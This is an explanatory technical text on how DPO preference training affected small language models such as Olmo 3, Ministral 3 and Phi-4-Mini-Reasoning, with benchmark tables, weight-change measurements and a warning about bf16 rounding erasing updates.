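The SFT stage for Think used about 2.3 million examples, mostly with reasoning written by larger models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The developers then ran more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, and scores fell on every benchmark. The same answers became useful when they paired each one with a rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO.

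| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (a development checkpoint) | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

This is delta learning, although Geng and colleagues had in mind a case where the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, about 13 points above the model in training, so its answers should have been worth copying. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that these answers were still weaker than the SFT data. Errors in the chosen answers may also have contributed. The developers had removed SFT answers that failed tests or broke instructions, but they filtered the chosen answers only by topic and for mentions of other models. A wrong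 chosen answer probably does less harm in DPO than in SFT if the rejected answer is much worse.

The final dataset had 200,000 pairs. Only about a tenth of its prompts were mathematical, 12% concerned programming, and a third were chat or instructions with precise constraints. Experiments with long chains of thought take a lot of compute, so the developers reused the three best prompt mixes from their work on Instruct, generated new answers with reasoning, and kept the mix that did best. They trained for one epoch. The table gives scores for the released checkpoints, averaged over three runs.

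| Benchmark | What it tests | SFT | DPO | Final, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
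| IFEval | precise instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | chat, corrected for length | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO raised 11 of the 17 scores that Ettinger and colleagues report and lowered six. The most convincing gain is 7.3 points in programming. The gain of 5.1 points on AIME 2025 amounts to one and a half problems out of 30, although averaging over many attempts removes most of the luck in sampling. DPO also undid a little of what the model had learned from SFT. It lowered the IFEval score even though about 11% of the prompts contained precise instructions of the kind IFEval tests. The larger Qwen model's answers are better on the whole, but nobody checked whether each one obeyed its instructions. Reinforcement learning, which included this check, then raised the IFEval score by 12.3 points.

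### Reinforcement learning with and without DPO

The developers also ran reinforcement learning on the SFT model without DPO. They used a modified GRPO, with rewards from programs and, for chat, from an LLM judge. Each score below comes from a single run, and the runs that included reinforcement learning used 1,000 steps of it.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
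|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, nearly their sum, so the model mostly learned different things from each stage. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model never overtakes the DPO model after reinforcement learning. The SFT model did finish ahead on IFEval and ZebraLogic, but by half a point or less, which means little in single runs.

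The two methods also require different amounts of computation. The main reinforcement learning run for Think took about 15 days, or six with improved software, because the model had to write answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens throughout training. DPO also needed 400,000 long answers, but other models could write these once, before training, and developers can reuse them. For a developer with one or two GPUs, the published preference pairs are probably the most useful part of the release.

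To test whether DPO raised accuracy only by making the model give its most common answer more often, the developers let the models attempt each AIME problem up to 32 times and counted the problems each solved at least once. Even with 32 attempts, the DPO model solved more than the SFT model, so it could find solutions that the SFT model seldom or never found. This helps explain why the DPO model was the better starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs some correct attempts to reward.

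### How Olmo 3 Instruct's developers chose its pairs

DPO changed Instruct much more than Think.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

Its preference data combined three sources. Some pairs again matched a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, with chain of thought switched off. For others, a GPT model judged answers from a pool of models. Another 10,000 prompts were multi-turn conversations in which the two versions differed only in the last turn, so the preference label applied only to that turn.

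The SFT checkpoint averaged 51.9, and training it on the previous Olmo's preference data raised the average to 55.5. The developers then made judged pairs with a better judge and better answering models, but these gave only 55.4 because the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Including weak models in the pool raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. The Qwen pairs, which needed no judge, gave 57.6.

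Combining the judged pairs with the Qwen pairs gave an average score of 60.4 across nine benchmarks, and Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two sources complement each other. But about two thirds of the gain over the Qwen pairs alone came from BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination leads by about one point on average.

In tests with the Qwen pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. This matches the rise and fall in the experiments on over-optimisation, with a peak that depends on the skill. The developers therefore tuned the amount of data along with the learning rate. The released mixes have 200,000 prompts for Think and 260,000 for Instruct, so the range from the test is not a rule even for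 Olmo 3. Choosing prompts by subject was also unreliable, since adding programming prompts lowered programming scores.

The pairs also had a strong bias toward longer answers. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat and multi-turn pairs, the developers kept only those whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on AIME and MATH. Some of DPO's large gain in mathematics therefore probably came from getting a model that answers directly to write out more of its working.

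The developers accepted the lower scores because, in informal testing, they almost always preferred the model that gave shorter answers. That model was also better after reinforcement learning, despite its lower scores after DPO. Training from the wordier checkpoints became unstable earlier. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in that stage.

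### Two relatives of Olmo 3

A few months before Olmo 3, Hugging Face used the same two Qwen models to write reasoning pairs for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. It then trained SmolLM3 on those pairs with Anchored Preference Optimization instead of DPO. Most developers of open reasoning models at the time skipped preference training, and Ettinger and colleagues name SmolLM3 as an exception. SmolLM3 was worse at handling long documents after post-training, partly because of an earlier stage of reasoning training. Hugging Face recovered most of the loss by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.

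In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B with recurrent layers, which need far less memory for long texts. They reused Olmo 3's post-training recipe as a proof of concept. The model's main advantage is that it needs fewer pretraining tokens, so the paper offers little evidence about DPO.

### Ministral 3: online DPO as the last stage

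Olmo 3's developers used DPO mainly to improve skills and prepare for reinforcement learning, whereas Mistral used it as the last training stage, to improve how its models converse. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal et al., 2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which Mistral cut down from a 24-billion-parameter model and retrained. The Instruct versions went through SFT and then online DPO, and the Reasoning versions went through SFT, GRPO and then online DPO.

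Mistral's reward model estimates the probability $p$ that the first of two sampled answers is better. The loss uses this probability directly, instead of declaring one answer the winner. With $m$ as the first answer's implicit reward minus the second's, a loss of this kind is

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when the margin $m$ and the reward model's probability $p$ satisfy $\sigma(m)=p$. If $p$ is 80%, the loss stops widening the margin at 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it. The benefit depends on how well the reward model's probabilities match real preferences, so the developers adjusted them.

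Small models sometimes repeat the same words until they hit the length limit. Fixed preference pairs seldom teach a model to avoid this, because both answers normally end and so the loss is never computed on a loop. Online sampling produces loops, and Mistral automatically marks any looping answer as the loser instead of relying on the reward model to score it lower. Someone with a fixed dataset could sample loops from the model beforehand and add them as rejected answers, much as *DharmaOCR* kept degenerate text.

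Plain SFT on reasoning data made the 3-billion-parameter model wordy and repetitive, with answers that never ended. Training it instead to match a larger model's token probabilities reduced these problems before DPO began, so DPO accounts for only part of the repair. *Ministral 3* reports that online DPO worked significantly better than DPO on fixed pairs, but gives no figures for this comparison or for how often the model still looped.

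After GRPO, the Reasoning models solved hard problems well but were weaker in ordinary conversation. In the last stage, DPO, Mistral removed the chain of thought before the reward model scored each answer. Scores on chat benchmarks then improved substantially at 8 and 14 billion parameters, but at 3 billion, scores on public benchmarks did not improve significantly. Mistral still released the DPO version of the 3-billion-parameter model because its own human testers preferred it.

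The public benchmarks may have missed a real change in manner, or the internal test may have been lenient. Outsiders can't tell which without the internal test's numbers. The developers also found the 3-billion-parameter model more sensitive to its settings than the two larger models, so anyone training an assistant of that size has reason to test several learning rates before deciding that DPO does not help.

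Mistral's work also shows that reasoning can interfere with a persona. Adding long chains of thought to the SFT data for an Instruct model raised its science and mathematics scores, but in conversation the model began to talk to itself and second-guess its answers. Mistral also found that a small model came out substantially better when its larger teacher model in SFT had already gone through preference training. The small model kept this advantage after its own preference training, so using such a teacher could save small developers some work.

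The Chinese video company Bilibili released Index-1.9B in 2024, which covers persona in the narrower sense of playing a defined character. Its chat version was trained with SFT and DPO. A role-play version adds retrieval, which puts sample dialogue into the prompt so that users can define a character with a few lines. Because part of the character comes from the prompt, the model is not clean evidence of what DPO can store in 1.9 billion parameters.

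### Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, stage by stage

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, trained Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini for mathematics in four stages, raising its AIME 2024 score from 10.0% to 57.5%. The score was 50.0% after the DPO stage, but most of the gain up to that point came before DPO.

| After each stage | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
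| None (the original Phi-4-Mini) | 36.9 | 10.0 | 71.8 |
| Training on a large set of DeepSeek R1's solutions | 42.6 | 30.0 | 82.9 |
| SFT on a smaller, harder selection | 48.3 | 43.3 | 89.3 |
| DPO | 49.0 | 50.0 | 93.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.0 | 57.5 | 94.6 |

The DPO step added 6.7 points on AIME, the equivalent of two problems out of 30, after imitation of DeepSeek R1 had added 33.3. The gain of 4.3 points on MATH-500, or about 21 problems, is better evidence that DPO helped. On GPQA it added only 0.7 points, or between one and two questions.

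The preference pairs took almost no extra work to make. Xu and colleagues had sampled about eight solutions from DeepSeek R1 for each problem and used only the correct ones for imitation. For DPO, they paired the discarded wrong solutions with correct ones, keeping only problems of at least high-school level. A program checked the answers, and GPT-4o-mini rechecked those marked wrong, because the program sometimes rejected correct solutions in an unusual form. R1 wrote both solutions in each pair, but Phi-4-Mini's own solutions were probably similar to R1's after two stages of imitating it.

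In a chart caption, Xu and colleagues credit DPO with a large increase in the number of problems the model can solve in several attempts. But the chart compares the DPO model with the original Phi-4-Mini, so the increase includes the effect of both stages of imitation. They also did not run reinforcement learning without DPO, so the model may have reached 57.5% without DPO. Olmo 3 was trained both ways, and its average score after reinforcement learning was 2.2 points higher with DPO.

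Training Phi-4-Mini to imitate the examples in either of two small, carefully selected reasoning datasets lowered its MATH-500 score, from 71.8% to 57.8% with one and 47.0% with the other. Larger models had improved on the same data.

### What the stage scores leave mixed together

Developers usually change the data, the training method and the prompts all at once between two checkpoints. The second row of Olmo 3's table of development checkpoints is a rare exception. It gives the results of SFT on the same chosen answers, which show that the answers alone did not produce the gain. But nobody trained Olmo 3 on the same pairs with PPO, or Phi-4-Mini with more SFT in place of DPO, so their reports cannot show that DPO was the best use of those training stages.

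Developers also choose which checkpoint counts as the result of a stage. For Olmo 3, they trained with several learning rates and amounts of data and picked candidates partly by their scores on the evaluation suite. If ten candidates were equally good and each score had a random error of one point, the highest score would be 1.5 points too high on average. The next stage's gain would then look too small, because it is measured from that inflated score. Differences of a point or two between stages are therefore weak evidence of a real change, but the gain of 21.5 points on AlpacaEval for Olmo 3 Instruct is far too large to be explained by this selection.

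The choice of checkpoint can also lower DPO's score. For Instruct, the developers tried reinforcement learning on two DPO checkpoints, the one with the best average and one with slightly lower scores that they preferred in conversation. Companies also mostly publish recipes that worked, so a developer who tried DPO on a small model, saw no benefit and dropped it would seldom write a report.

The benchmarks in these tables hardly measure persona. AlpacaEval comes closest, but a judge's preference for an answer does not show whether the model is warm, blunt or consistent across conversations.

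### How far DPO moves the weights

Released checkpoints allow another kind of test, because anyone can subtract the weights before a training stage from those after it. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, October 2026) does this for several model families. The table gives the size of each stage's change as a percentage of the size of the starting weights, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. The SFT figures instead measure the change from the base model.

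| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 16.2% | 0.088% | 0.108% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 15.0% | 0.038% | 0.081% |
| Tülu 3 8B | – | 0.084% | 0.071% |
| Zephyr 7B | – | 0.140% | – |

For Olmo 3 Instruct, changing the weights by less than a thousandth nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect, so Shiromani proposes a measure called leverage. Leverage is the KL divergence that a change causes in the model's next-token predictions, divided by the average for random changes of the same size. Instruct's DPO change has a leverage of 6,165, compared with 5.7 for SFT and 665 for reinforcement learning. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the size, so a random change would have to be about 79 times as large as the DPO change to affect the predictions as much.

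These figures overstate how much DPO differs from SFT. Leverage generally falls as a run moves the weights further, and SFT had moved them much further than DPO. When Shiromani trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with both methods and compared them after weight changes of about 0.1%, DPO's leverage was only two to four times that of SFT. High leverage also does not mean the model improved, since a change that ruined its answers could have equally high leverage.

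Shiromani repeated the full DPO stage of one released model, the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2, in two runs. Each run used 378,301 pairs and took 8.6 hours on two H100 GPUs. The changes these runs made to the model matched those of the released DPO stage to within 1% in size and 4% in leverage. A training report with published data can therefore be precise enough for others to reproduce the training.

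Replacing only the loss in that recipe lowered the leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3, while replacing only the data lowered it by a factor of 1.8. The released loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model. Ivison and colleagues had found that data mattered more than the method, but they measured benchmark scores, and a change can strongly affect a model's predictions without improving them.

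### Updates that rounding removes

Shiromani's most practical finding is that a common way of saving memory can cause DPO's weight updates to be lost to rounding. Many programs load a model in the 16-bit format bf16 and update those weights directly, without keeping a 32-bit copy. In bf16, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. With the Adam optimiser, each update is roughly as large as the learning rate, so an update at a typical DPO rate of 5e-7 leaves that weight unchanged, however many times it is repeated.

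In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 99% of the weights did not change at this learning rate, and about 90% did not at 5e-6. SFT often uses higher learning rates, so the problem affects it less. Shiromani did not test whether this made the models' answers worse, but a developer whose DPO run seems to have no effect should check the number format before changing beta. With LoRA, keeping the small added matrices in 32-bit numbers avoids the problem and adds little overhead.

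Rounding also explains why many weights in released models appear unchanged by DPO. In Olmo 3 Think, 79% of the stored weights are identical before and after DPO, which could wrongly suggest that DPO works by adjusting a select few. The repeated Olmo 2 runs kept 32-bit weights during training, and about 48% of these became identical to the starting weights once Shiromani rounded them for storage. The same share is identical in the released Olmo 2 model, so its matching weights result from rounding for storage.

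### Scaling and thinning the update

A developer can also exaggerate a training stage by adding 1.5 times its weight change to the starting weights. If DPO had just moved the weights in a good direction, moving them further might improve the model more. Shiromani tested this on 150 GSM8K problems.

| Change | Before the stage | After the stage | With 1.5 times the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 74.0% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
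| Olmo 3 7B Think, DPO | 83.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 76.0% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 37.3% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, SFT | 68.7% | 82.7% | 30.7% |

Two of the DPO changes tolerated the exaggeration and two did not, while the much larger SFT change broke the model. Shiromani calls the tests inconclusive. Each score has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, and the prompts left out the chat format that these models expect. In a companion test on MATH-500 with the same kind of prompt, Instruct scored 41% before DPO and 39% after it, whereas Ettinger and colleagues measured a gain of 14.5 points on MATH. Exaggerated changes also often spoiled the answer's format before they spoiled the arithmetic. Nobody has yet tried scaling the changes on persona, where applying 0.5 or 1.5 times the change might weaken or strengthen a manner without further training.

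Removing most of the weight changes made by DPO has surprisingly little effect. For Olmo 2 1B, Shiromani kept a random tenth of the changes and multiplied them by ten to compensate. By the paper's figures, the resulting model's KL divergence from the full DPO model was only about 1.6% of the divergence that DPO itself had caused. The effect of DPO must therefore be spread across many weights rather than concentrated in a small group.

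A study of GPT-2 suggests what such a thin, widespread change does. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues found vectors in the model's layers that promote toxic words, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. DPO left the vectors almost unchanged, but small shifts across many layers moved the model's internal state away from the conditions that activate them. The researchers brought the toxicity back by making the vectors easier to activate. GPT-2 is small and old, and toxicity is easier to locate in a model than a manner of speaking. But if persona training works the same way, the baking assistant's gushing manner is still in the weights after DPO, and later fine-tuning on unrelated data could bring it back.
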